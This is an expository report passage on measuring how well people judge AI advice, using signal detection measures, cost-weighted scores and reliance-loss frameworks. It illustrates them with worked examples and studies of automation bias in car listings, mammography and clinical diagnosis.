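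Mishra and colleagues reach the same conclusion without using d'. If people just agreed with the AI more often, whether or not it was right, each one-point rise in the percentage of right advice they accepted would come with a one-point fall in the percentage of wrong advice they overrode. The actual fall was 0.88 points.

Showing the separate verdicts had most of its effect on listings where the two agreed. On those listings, acceptance of right advice rose from 70.8% to 80.0%, and overrides of wrong advice fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. As a result, c rose from 0.43 to 0.76, while d' fell from 0.23 to 0.17. On listings where the verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict changed almost nothing.

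Participants seem to have treated agreement between the AI's separate verdicts as confirmation, but it was unrelated to whether the overall verdict was right. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its separate verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share a mistake. Participants weren't necessarily foolish to rely on agreement, because they received no feedback that could have shown them it was uninformative, and in a real system it might well be a good sign.

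Discrimination was poor with every display. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists the ability to detect relevant cues as a precondition for successfully monitoring a system. In this experiment, the listings may have contained few clues to the AI's errors, or participants may have overlooked them. The explanations described how the AI reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car. Mishra and colleagues did not record whether participants looked at the separate verdicts on each trial.

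### Telling people to be sceptical

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether a warning improves performance. In four experiments, 131 people classified images, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice they believed came from an AI. Some distinguished real photographs from AI-generated ones, and others sorted coloured shapes by a rule they had to work out. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first. Its expected accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks, before returning to 90%.

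Both groups read that the AI was very good at the task, might make some errors, and was worth using. One group also read that people can often notice such errors, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

| Instruction | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 54.0% | 14.1% | 1.17 | 0.49 |
| Sceptical | 55.8% | 14.9% | 1.19 | 0.45 |

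The warning hardly changed either measure. Peters and Scharlau's own analysis compares each person's d', a measure of how well they classified the images, with and without advice. The sceptical group gained slightly less from right advice, and wrong advice harmed them at most slightly less. But a few sentences before a session of 216 images are a weak way to create distrust, so the experiment doesn't show what a stronger warning would do.

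Participants' own ratings of their trust in the AI are more informative. People who reported more trust gained more from right advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more from wrong advice (−0.39). This would be expected if people who trust the AI more need to be more certain it is wrong before they override it. There is no sign that they were better or worse at recognising errors.

### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

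Two people can be equally accurate while tending towards opposite mistakes. Suppose both have a d' of 1.5 in a task where half the cases contain a target. One has a c of 0.3, misses 33% of the targets and raises false alarms on 15% of the cases without one. The other has a c of −0.3, misses 15% of the targets and raises false alarms on 33% of the cases without one. Both are right 76% of the time.

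*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) looked for such differences among 290 people who judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. One group worked alone. Three groups saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The first of these saw only the recommendation, the second also saw an explanation, and the third also had a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but received no recommendation. Everyone judged ten sets with feedback and then ten without.

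In this study a hit means finding a theme that is there, so the threshold is how much evidence people need before they say "present", not how ready they are to override advice. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups. But all three groups with recommendations had thresholds 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the group working alone. The group that only explored the evidence did not differ significantly in threshold from the group working alone. People who knew more about the task had better discrimination, but their knowledge did not predict their threshold.

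Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, which may be too harsh. The baseline threshold was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to report a theme, and the recommendations moved them towards neutral. Needing less evidence could be dangerous when naming a suspect in a criminal investigation, the setting Benk and Miller have in mind, but it might be an improvement in a search for missing children. The finding of equal discrimination is also tentative, because each person made only ten decisions in each phase and the study may have failed to detect a small difference. The study does show convincingly that comparing accuracy alone would have missed a real effect of the recommendations.

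### Advice compared with an independent vote

If people are poor at judging advice, an organisation can avoid asking them to. Berger and colleagues compared the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision, with a procedure in which a person and an AI decide each case separately. If the two agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers simulated this procedure using answers people had given without AI advice, taken from ten existing datasets. The datasets cover more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest.

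Berger and colleagues found the independent votes more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The difference comes from how each procedure settles disagreements:

| When the person first disagreed with the AI | Right AI answer chosen | Wrong AI answer rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same person decides, having seen the advice | 34% | 80% | 0.43 | −0.63 |
| A second person decides independently | 71% | 47% | 0.48 | 0.31 |

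In the last two columns, a negative c means readiness to reject the AI's answer, following this report's convention. Berger and colleagues attribute the poor results of advice to both weak discrimination and too little reliance. By these averages, the second person was hardly better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. The advantage came almost entirely from being less inclined to reject the AI, which was right in most disagreements.

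The second person may not have been needed, though. In an average 100 cases, there were 34 disagreements, and the AI was right in 21 of them and wrong in 13. People with advice would settle about 17 or 18 of the 34 correctly and second voters about 21, but always siding with the AI would also settle 21 correctly. These rough averages hide large differences between tasks. In the datasets where people with advice already did better than the AI, independent votes raised accuracy further.

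In the running example, if an independent second reviewer were right 76% of the time in every kind of case, they would settle about 27 of the 36 disagreements correctly, for a final score of 87 compared with C's 84. In practice, the cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. At the rates Berger and colleagues found, the second reviewer would settle about 22 correctly, for a score of 82. Either way, a second person would have to review 36 of every 100 cases.

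Berger and colleagues also use d' and c to identify what might help in each dataset. In one, people could barely tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones (51% right), while the AI was right 87% of the time. They could have improved greatly by accepting more advice, without getting better at judging it. For book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so people with advice would have matched the independent votes only if they had become much better at telling good advice from bad. Adding explanations to the advice produced no clear pattern in either measure.

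One weakness of the figures for advice is that, in four of the ten datasets, nobody answered the same cases with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues inferred how often people changed their minds by comparing separate groups. Their model still predicted which procedure would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons, including those with explanations.

### Few errors and perfect records

With only 20 planted errors, d' is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.2 for C and from about 0.2 to 1.6 for B. The interval for c is always half as wide, because the formula halves the sum. A test of this size can therefore detect a difference in threshold as large as the one between C and D, but not a difference in discrimination as large as the one between B and C. If an evaluator finds a significant change in c but none in d', the reason may be that the test is better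 at detecting changes in c.

Short tests also produce many rates of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compares two common remedies. One replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases of that kind. The other, called the log-linear rule, adds 0.5 to each of the four counts, even when none is zero. Peh and colleagues recommend using the log-linear rule for checking tasks and estimating d' across several tasks.

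Applied to reviewer A, the log-linear rule produces an odd result. A overrode none of the 20 wrong recommendations and none of the 80 right ones:

- H becomes 0.5 ÷ 21 = 2.4%, and z(H) is −1.98.
- F becomes 0.5 ÷ 81 = 0.6%, and z(F) is −2.50.
- d' is therefore 0.52.

Reviewer A accepted everything and so showed no discrimination, but the log-linear rule still gives A a positive d' because the half-case it adds is a larger share of the 20 wrong recommendations than of the 80 right ones. The 1/(2N) rule doesn't fix this, as it gives A a d' of 0.54. With five wrong recommendations and 95 right ones, the log-linear rule would give A a d' of 1.18, well above B's score on the original test. Under the same rule, a reviewer who overrode all 100 of the original recommendations would get −0.52, as though they preferred wrong advice.

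The problem disappears if the test contains equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, though the test is then less like real work. Evaluators can also divide the correction in proportion to the number of cases of each kind, adding 0.2 to each count for wrong advice and 0.8 to each count for right advice, which makes A's d' exactly 0. At the least, they should report the four raw counts so that readers can see when a score comes from the correction.

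Repeating the test until the person makes a mistake is not necessarily better than applying a correction. In *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*, Brown and White found that many arbitrary corrections gave better estimates than rerunning the conditions that had caused the problem.

### Unequal curves and pooled people

The formulas assume that doubt varies as much for right advice as for wrong advice. That may well be false, since some wrong advice is absurd and some is nearly perfect. Suppose doubt about right advice has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while doubt about wrong advice has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A reviewer who overrides when doubt passes 1.5 will override 50% of wrong advice and 7% of right advice, for a d' of 1.50. If the reviewer lowers the threshold to 0.5, those rates rise to 75% and 31%, and d' falls to 1.17.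 The lower d' makes the reviewer look worse at recognising errors, although they have only become more suspicious.

One person's yes/no answers in a single condition cannot show whether the two curves differ in width. The answers give only two numbers, H and F, but the model with unequal curves has three unknowns, as Lages (2024) explains in *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses*. Researchers can collect confidence ratings, or test the same person under different rewards or error rates, to see how H and F change together. Lages instead proposes a model that uses the variation between people and assumes that the ratio of the two curves' widths is the same for everyone.

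Pooling different people's decisions causes a different distortion. Suppose two reviewers both have a d' of 2, but one overrides readily (c = −1) and the other reluctantly (c = 1). The first overrides 98% of wrong advice and 50% of right advice, while the second overrides 50% and 2%. If they judge equal numbers of cases, their combined rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d' of only 1.28. Mixing easy and hard cases can have a similar effect. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* gives an example where half the items have a d' of 3 and half a d' of 1, but the combined estimate does not equal the average of 2.

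The values above for the used-car experiment combine decisions from different people, so they probably understate how well individuals could tell right advice from wrong. The comparison between displays is more reliable, provided that people's thresholds varied about as much in each group. When each person sees enough wrong advice, an evaluator can calculate d' for each person and average the results. When each person sees only a few pieces of wrong advice, a hierarchical model is better because it estimates each person's d' and c together with the group's averages, and so relies less on any one person's few decisions. Peters and Scharlau used such a model, partly because their participants saw far more right advice than wrong, which makes the estimates for trials with wrong advice less certain.

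## Scoring overrides by what they gain or cost

A count of mistakes leaves out how much harm each one does. Suppose an AI system reads chest scans and advises which patients can go home without further tests. If a doctor accepts wrong advice, a tumour may go untreated for months. If the doctor overrides right advice, a healthy patient has an unnecessary scan. An evaluator can set a price for each kind of mistake and add up the total:

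total cost = missed errors × cost of a missed error + needless overrides × cost of a needless override

A missed error here is any wrong advice the person accepted. The table gives the four reviewers' total costs when a needless override costs 1 and a missed error costs 1, 3 or 10.

| Reviewer | Missed errors | Needless overrides | Missed error costs 1 | Costs 3 | Costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
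| A, always yields | 20 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 200 |
| B, yields at random | 12 | 10 | 22 | 46 | 130 |
| C, chooses | 8 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 88 |
| D, never yields | 4 | 20 | 24 | 32 | 60 |

D misses four fewer errors than C but makes 12 more needless overrides, so they score the same when a missed error does three times as much harm as a needless override. Above that ratio, D is better. A is best only if a needless override does more than one and a half times as much harm as a missed error, and B is never best.

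Being quick to override can therefore be right where errors are serious, even if it comes from general distrust. D still gets no credit for judgement, because above a ratio of three, C would also do better to ignore the AI, as D does.

### The best threshold

For a single yes/no case, a person should override when the expected cost of accepting is higher than the expected cost of overriding. That happens when the chance that the advice is wrong exceeds

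cost of a needless override ÷ (cost of a needless override + cost of a missed error)

If a missed error and a needless override cost the same, overriding is better when the advice is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If a missed error costs four times as much, that cut-off falls to 20%. In the example of the mismatched dates, the advice was wrong in 30 of the 125 files with the weaker clue, or 24%, so with equal costs the reviewer did best to accept it. If a needless override costs 1 and a missed error costs 4, accepting the advice in all 125 files would cost 120 and overriding it in all of them would cost 95, so overriding is better.

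Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the general formula for the threshold c that maximises reward. Applied to advice, with ln as the natural logarithm, it becomes:

best c = [ln(right advice ÷ wrong advice) + ln(cost of a needless override ÷ cost of a missed error)] ÷ d'

The reviewers' AI gives 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones, a ratio of 4, and ln 4 is 1.39. If a missed error and a needless override are equally bad, the best threshold for C, whose d' is 1.53, is 0.90. C's actual threshold is 0.51, so C overrides slightly too readily, though under the model the loss is only about one point in 100. If a missed error is four times as bad as a needless override, the best threshold is 0. C's threshold would be ideal if a missed error were about 1.8 times as bad, and D's if it were about 4.5 times as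 bad.

The next table uses the formula to show what share of wrong advice, and what share of right advice, a reviewer with a d' of 1.5 should override.

| Cost of a missed error | AI wrong 20% of the time: wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | AI wrong 2% of the time: wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 5% | 3% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 77% | 23% | 18% | 0.8% |
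| 10 | 91% | 44% | 38% | 4% |
| 50 | 99% | 82% | 78% | 23% |

When the AI is wrong 2% of the time, this reviewer should let most errors through, even if each does ten times as much harm as a needless override. Overriding more often would increase the total harm, though an auditor who found that the reviewer had missed 62% of the errors might suspect carelessness. To reduce the harm, the organisation would need a reviewer who is better at telling good advice from bad, or a better way for this one to check the advice.

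Because the formula divides by d', poor judges need more extreme thresholds. With a d' of 0.5, equal costs and an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, the best threshold is 2.8. At that threshold, the reviewer should override less than 1% of wrong advice, which is practically A's policy.

In tasks with more than two answers, the threshold should be higher still, because a failed override gains nothing.

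### When the advice can point either way

A single weight for missed errors works when all the advice that matters points the same way, such as when the AI recommends sending patients home. If the AI also recommends admitting some patients, the weights swap for that advice, because accepting it when it is wrong wastes a bed, while overriding it when it is right sends a sick patient home.

Suppose wrongly sending a patient home is 20 times as bad as wrongly admitting one. The doctor should override "send home" when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%, but override "admit" only when that chance exceeds 20 in 21, or about 95%. A doctor who distrusted all advice equally would be safe when advised to send a patient home but dangerous when advised to admit one. Evaluators should therefore calculate a separate threshold for each recommendation, since averaging the two would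 hide this problem.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) also derives two cut-offs for people who work with an alarm, but for a different reason. A problem is more likely when a reliable alarm sounds than when it stays silent, so people should need less evidence of their own to report a problem when the alarm sounds.

### Choosing the prices and telling people

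Few hospitals could say how many unnecessary scans are as bad as one missed tumour. An evaluator can avoid false precision by reporting how many times worse a missed error must be than a needless override for the ranking to change. If D is better than C whenever a missed error is more than three times as bad, a manager who knows only that it is more than ten times as bad can tell that D is better.

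Peh and colleagues' hiring test caps a candidate's score on a task after a serious failure, instead of subtracting a fixed penalty, so good work elsewhere in the task cannot make up for it. They tried this on simulated candidates. When each area of the test had only one task, a single careless fault failed the whole area. With two shorter tasks per area, averaging kept a careless fault from failing the area, but a leak of private information still failed it. A cap suits mistakes that nobody should ever make, but if it applied only to missed AI errors, candidates could protect themselves by overriding everything.

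People taking the test should know how much each kind of error counts. If the instructions ask only for accuracy, someone who accepts advice with a 24% chance of being wrong is following them, and it is unfair to mark that person down later because one kind of error counted four times as much as the other. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that an experiment can show flawed judgement only if a rational person could have worked out the best response from the information provided. To do so, the person must know how answers will be scored and have some idea of how the evidence relates to the outcome. They found 39 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, and only ten met this standard in at least one condition.

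### Separating how often from when

The usual definition of appropriate reliance can lead to contradictory diagnoses, as B's record showed. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues measure how often people follow the AI separately from whether they follow it in the right cases, both in points gained or lost. With reviewer C as the example, their framework works as follows:

1. Find the reliance level, which is the same as the switch rate. C's is 16 of 36, or 44%.
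2. Find the rational baseline, which is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better. Here the AI scores 80 and the person 76, so the baseline is 80.
3. Find the rational benchmark, which is the expected score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and chooses between them. If this judge could settle every disagreement correctly, the benchmark would be 96. Combining the person and the AI could then add at most 96 − 80 = 16 points.
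4. Find the appropriate reliance level, which is how often the rational judge chooses the AI's answer. Here it is 20 of 36 disagreements, or 56%. Guo and colleagues define under-reliance as a reliance level below this and over-reliance as one above it.
5. Find the best possible score at the person's own reliance level. A perfect judge who had to choose the AI exactly 16 times would do so only where it was right, and would keep the first judgement in the other 20 disagreements, where it was right 16 times. With the 60 right answers on which the person and the AI agreed, that makes 92.

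The two losses follow from these scores:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at the person's reliance level − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

C's reliance loss is (96 − 92) ÷ 16 = 0.25, and its discrimination loss is (92 − 84) ÷ 16 = 0.50. The two losses add up to 0.75 of the possible gain, and C achieved the remaining 0.25.

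| Reviewer | Reliance level | Best score at that level | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always yields | 100% | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B, yields at random | 50% | 94 | 78 | 0.125 | 1.00 |
| C, chooses | 44% | 92 | 84 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| D, never yields | 0% | 76 | 76 | 1.25 | 0 |

B followed the AI slightly too rarely, in 50% of disagreements instead of 56%, but lost very little by it. Nearly all of B's loss came from following the AI in the wrong cases. This resolves the contradiction in B's record, which looked like over-reliance when sorted by outcome.

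### Why zero discrimination loss is no praise

A and D both have a discrimination loss of zero, the best possible result, although neither weighed the advice. Someone who follows the AI in all 36 disagreements, or in none, has no choice about which ones to follow it in. Only one score is possible at either of those reliance levels, so it is also the best score at that level.

One way to deal with this is to compare each person's score with the average score they would get by choosing the same number of AI answers at random. For C, that average is about 78. The best possible score was 92 and C reached 84, which is 44% of the way from the random score to the best one. B gets 0% on this scale. For A and D, the random and best scores are the same, so the calculation gives no result, which is appropriate because they never made a choice.

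Reliance loss also needs careful interpretation, because it measures what a perfect judge would gain by changing how often they follow the AI. C, who is not a perfect judge, would reach the appropriate level of 56% by accepting four more recommendations, but would lose about one point if those four were picked at random from the 20 that C overrode. B would do best to follow the AI every time. The "appropriate" level is therefore a poor target for anyone whose discrimination is weak. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that trying to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

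### A realistic benchmark

A benchmark of 96 is valid only if a rational judge can always tell which answer is right, and real evidence is rarely that good. A rational judge who sees a 60% chance that the AI is right will follow the AI's advice and be wrong four times in ten.

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) call reliance "outcome-graded" when it is judged by its outcome and "strategy-graded" when it is judged by the information available. The framework by Guo and colleagues is strategy-graded, but using a benchmark of 96 reintroduces hindsight.

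Suppose the only useful clue in the 36 disagreements is whether two dates in the file match. The AI is wrong in 12 of the 16 files where the dates don't match and in 4 of the 20 where they do. A rational reviewer overrides the AI when the dates don't match and accepts its advice when they do, which gives the right decision in 28 of the disagreements and a score of 88. C's score of 84 is now halfway from the baseline to the benchmark, instead of a quarter of the way.

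With the realistic benchmark, the best expected score at C's reliance level is 85.6. C's reliance loss becomes 0.30 and the discrimination loss 0.20. This also changes the diagnosis of C's main problem from choosing the wrong cases, under the hindsight benchmark, to following the AI too rarely.

In practice nobody knows the exact benchmark, but Guo and colleagues show how to put upper and lower bounds on it. When every case is different, as with written reviews, treating the recorded answers as all there is to know makes each case's outcome certain. This gives an upper bound because it relies on hindsight. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, find the better choice for each group, and check on separate data that the result holds. Making the groups finer uses more of the available information but eventually overfits the recorded answers.

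The benchmark's rational judge can also choose only between the person's answer and the AI's, so it cannot correct the four errors they share. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures the value of all available information, including what the person or the AI leaves unused.

A more accurate AI does not necessarily leave more room for a person to improve on its advice. Suppose the four reviewers get a new AI that is right in 90 of 100 cases, but they make the same mistake as the AI in the other ten. The baseline and the benchmark are then both 90, so the reviewers cannot score higher however well they judge when to follow the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the general point that the value of AI assistance usually depends on the combined value of the person's and the AI's information, not on the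 AI's information alone.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to data from three earlier experiments. They used the hindsight version of the benchmark, then repeated the analysis with grouped cases and reached the same conclusions.

In the first experiment, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They did better when the AI gave them more help, and best when they saw its predictions along with its accuracy. But in every condition, they would have done better by always following the AI. The rational benchmark was only slightly higher than the score from always following the AI, so people's own answers could add almost nothing. Guo and colleagues conclude that the task was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together. Berger and colleagues report a wide gap in accuracy between the AI and unaided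 people for the same data, which fits this conclusion.

People who saw the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap of influential words, though the two groups had similar reliance losses. Guo and colleagues suggest that knowing the accuracy helped people tell when the AI was better than they were. This is a little surprising, because people can't tell from one overall figure which recommendations are wrong. Both losses are fractions of a very small possible gain, which magnifies minor differences.

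The second experiment, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, used multiple-choice questions from the LSAT and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with AI advice did better than either the AI or people working alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results. The researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but this accounted for very little of their loss. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and they achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

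A designer would therefore barely have helped these people by telling them to trust the AI less, but might have helped by adding explanations that showed where it tends to fail. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when they let people check the answer. For example, if an AI claims that a maze has a way out and highlights the path, anyone can check by following it.

In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others made their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. The reanalysis found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought them closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them judge when to rely on the AI.

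Guo and colleagues also report that people scored higher when they gave probabilities than when they answered yes or no. Much of that may come from the scoring rule, which subtracts the squared error from 1. If a defendant has a 60% chance of rearrest, answering "60%" scores 0.76 on average and answering "yes" scores 0.60, although both answers may reflect the same belief. Better evidence that giving probabilities helps is that people with AI advice outscored people working alone on the probability task but only matched them on the yes/no task. However, the framework assumes that people choose one of two answers, and probabilities let them give an answer in between.

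### Comparing the measures

The table lists the main measures for yes/no decisions. A reviewer can score well for the wrong reason on any of them except the threshold c, which has no good or bad direction until someone sets the costs.

| Measure | A / B / C / D | What it rewards | Data needed | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 100% / 82% / 80% / 64% | Deference | Advice, final answers | Accept everything |
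| Final score | 80 / 78 / 84 / 76 | Right answers from any source | Final answers, truth | Accept everything from a good AI |
| Gain over the better of AI alone and person alone | 0 / −2 / +4 / −4 | Adding something to the AI | Final score, both scores alone | Do badly alone, if that sets the baseline |
| Errors caught | 0 / 8 / 12 / 16 | Suspicion | Advice, final answers, truth | Override everything |
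| Over-reliance rate (lower is better) | 100% / 60% / 40% / 20% | Suspicion | Same | Override everything |
| Under-reliance rate (lower is better) | 0% / 12.5% / 10% / 25% | Deference | Same | Accept everything |
| Switch rate | 100% / 50% / 44% / 0% | Yielding to the AI | First judgements, advice, final answers | Always switch |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | 0 / 0.50 / 0.75 / 1 | Keeping one's own answer | Same, plus truth | Never switch |
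| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | 1 / 0.50 / 0.60 / 0 | Switching to the AI's answer | Same | Always switch |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 56% / 50% / 67% / 44% | Siding with whoever is right | Same | Always side with whoever is usually right |
| d', all cases | 0 / 0.90 / 1.53 / 1.52 | Discrimination and skill at the task | Advice, final answers, truth | Be good at the task and ignore the advice |
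| d', disagreements only | 0 / 0 / 0.93 / 0 | Choosing well between two answers | Same, plus first judgements | Give careless first answers to easy cases, then correct them |
| Threshold (c) | 2.33 / 0.70 / 0.51 / −0.08 | Nothing until costs are known | Advice, final answers, truth | Adjust it to suit the examiner |
| Total cost, with a missed error costing 5 | 100 / 70 / 48 / 40 | Avoiding the dearer mistake | Same, plus prices | Choose the prices afterwards |
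| Reliance loss (lower is better) | 1.00 / 0.125 / 0.25 / 1.25 | Following the AI about as often as a perfect judge | First judgements, advice, final answers, truth, a benchmark | Toss a coin with the right odds |
| Discrimination loss (lower is better) | 0 / 1.00 / 0.50 / 0 | Following the AI in the right cases | Same | Accept everything or override everything |

A's d' and c use the correction that divides the added case in proportion to the amounts of right and wrong advice.

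### A minimum set to report

The ways of gaming these measures mostly pull in opposite directions, so a few of them together are much harder to fool than any one alone. A study or an audit should report at least the following:

- The scores of the AI alone, people alone and people with the AI, on the same or comparable cases.
- How much right advice and how much wrong advice people accepted and overrode, as four raw counts.
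- RSR and RAIR, with the number of cases behind each, if people gave first judgements.
- d' and c, with their uncertainty.
- The cost ratio that the evaluator chose beforehand and told people about, and the ratio at which the conclusion would change.

A report on C would show that the person and the AI together get 84 of 100 decisions right, compared with 80 for the AI alone and 76 for the person alone. C overrides 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 8 of the 80 right ones, keeps 12 of 16 right first judgements, and corrects 12 of 20 wrong ones. C has a d' of 1.53, with an interval from about 0.9 to 2.2, and a c of 0.51. C does better than D unless a missed error does more than three times as much harm as a needless override. The two losses are worth adding when there are enough decisions to estimate a realistic benchmark.

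Evaluators often leave out the scores for working alone. Only about five of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured how accuracy with AI advice differed from accuracy without it. C's 84 means little without the AI's own score. With an AI that scores 80 alone, C's review adds four points. If the AI scored 90 alone, the same 84 would mean that the review lowered the score by six points.

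## How often people catch wrong advice in skilled work

The mammography experiment mentioned earlier, with 12 wrong suggestions in 40, is probably the best-known test of whether trained people catch an AI's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported how 27 radiologists rated the images on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from an AI system. The group sizes below come from a press release by RSNA, the journal's publisher, titled *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

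| Radiologists | Number | Right rating after a right suggestion | Right rating after a wrong suggestion | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column averages the two rates, weighted by the test's mix of 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. Only the very experienced group, which had just five members, scored that high.

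When the suggestion was right, all three groups of radiologists overrode it with a wrong rating in about 18–20% of cases. When the suggestion was wrong, 55–80% of their ratings were wrong too. In some of those cases, the radiologist may have rejected the suggestion but chosen another wrong category, because BI-RADS has several. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow suggestions that put a mammogram in too high a category.

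### Separating bad advice from hard cases

RSNA describes experienced radiologists' accuracy as falling from 82% to 45.5%. The first figure is their accuracy when they saw right suggestions and the second when they saw wrong ones, so neither measures unaided reading. The gap between them combines the benefit of right advice, the harm of wrong advice and any difference in how hard the two sets of cases were.

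A small trial with a control group shows how much this can matter. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes the design. Researchers randomly divided 22 physicians into two groups, and both diagnosed the same 16 written cases. One group also saw an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses, which left out the right one in eight of the cases. The results are in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*:

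| | Right diagnosis on the list | Right diagnosis missing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians who saw the list | 84.1% | 30.7% | 53 points |
| Physicians who did not | 72.7% | 38.6% | 34 points |

Physicians were 53 points less accurate with wrong lists than with correct ones, mostly because the AI failed on cases that were hard for people too. The control group, who never saw a list, also did 34 points worse on those cases. Without that group, the whole gap would have appeared to be the effect of the wrong lists. Compared with no list, correct lists raised accuracy by 11 points and wrong ones lowered it by 8, and either difference could have been due to chance. Dratsch and colleagues planted their errors, which makes such an imbalance in difficulty less likely, but we still can't tell how their radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms without AI advice.

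AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another experiment, in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. Readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. Some may have missed cancers because they hardly looked at them, rather than because they weighed the evidence and sided with the AI.

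Wrong advice from people may be as harmful as wrong advice from AI. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, summarise an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians saw human-written advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Inaccurate advice lowered their accuracy under either label.

### Advice with a consistent bias

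In a 2023 experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would notice when an AI was wrong for an identifiable reason. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with respiratory failure. Their diagnoses were correct about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heatmap showed which parts of the chest X-ray it had used. Deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

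The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density instead of the lungs, which gave clinicians a chance to catch the error, but they did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues would call this a systematic error, which people can learn to recognise, but The Hospitalist reports that each clinician saw only nine cases, which left very little time to discover a pattern.

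A standard prediction without a heatmap raises accuracy by 2.9 points, and a biased one lowers it by 11.3. These figures suggest that a system lowers accuracy overall once more than about 20% of its predictions are biased.

### When the AI withholds its advice

One remedy is to hide advice that is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Each clinician treated nine patients with respiratory failure and decided separately whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, which treat its three common causes. They treated the first three patients alone and had AI predictions for the other six. For three of those six, the AI was wrong about at least one cause.

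The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to two groups. One group saw every prediction, and the other saw a message in place of each wrong prediction saying that the model was deferring to them. The researchers used the known diagnoses to find and hide every wrong prediction, and they also hid a few right ones for realism. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and would probably do worse. The table covers only the predictions the researchers marked for hiding.

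| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When people saw wrong advice, they made the wrong decision half the time. Without any AI, they were wrong 38% of the time, so roughly three quarters of the errors that might look like over-reliance would have happened anyway.

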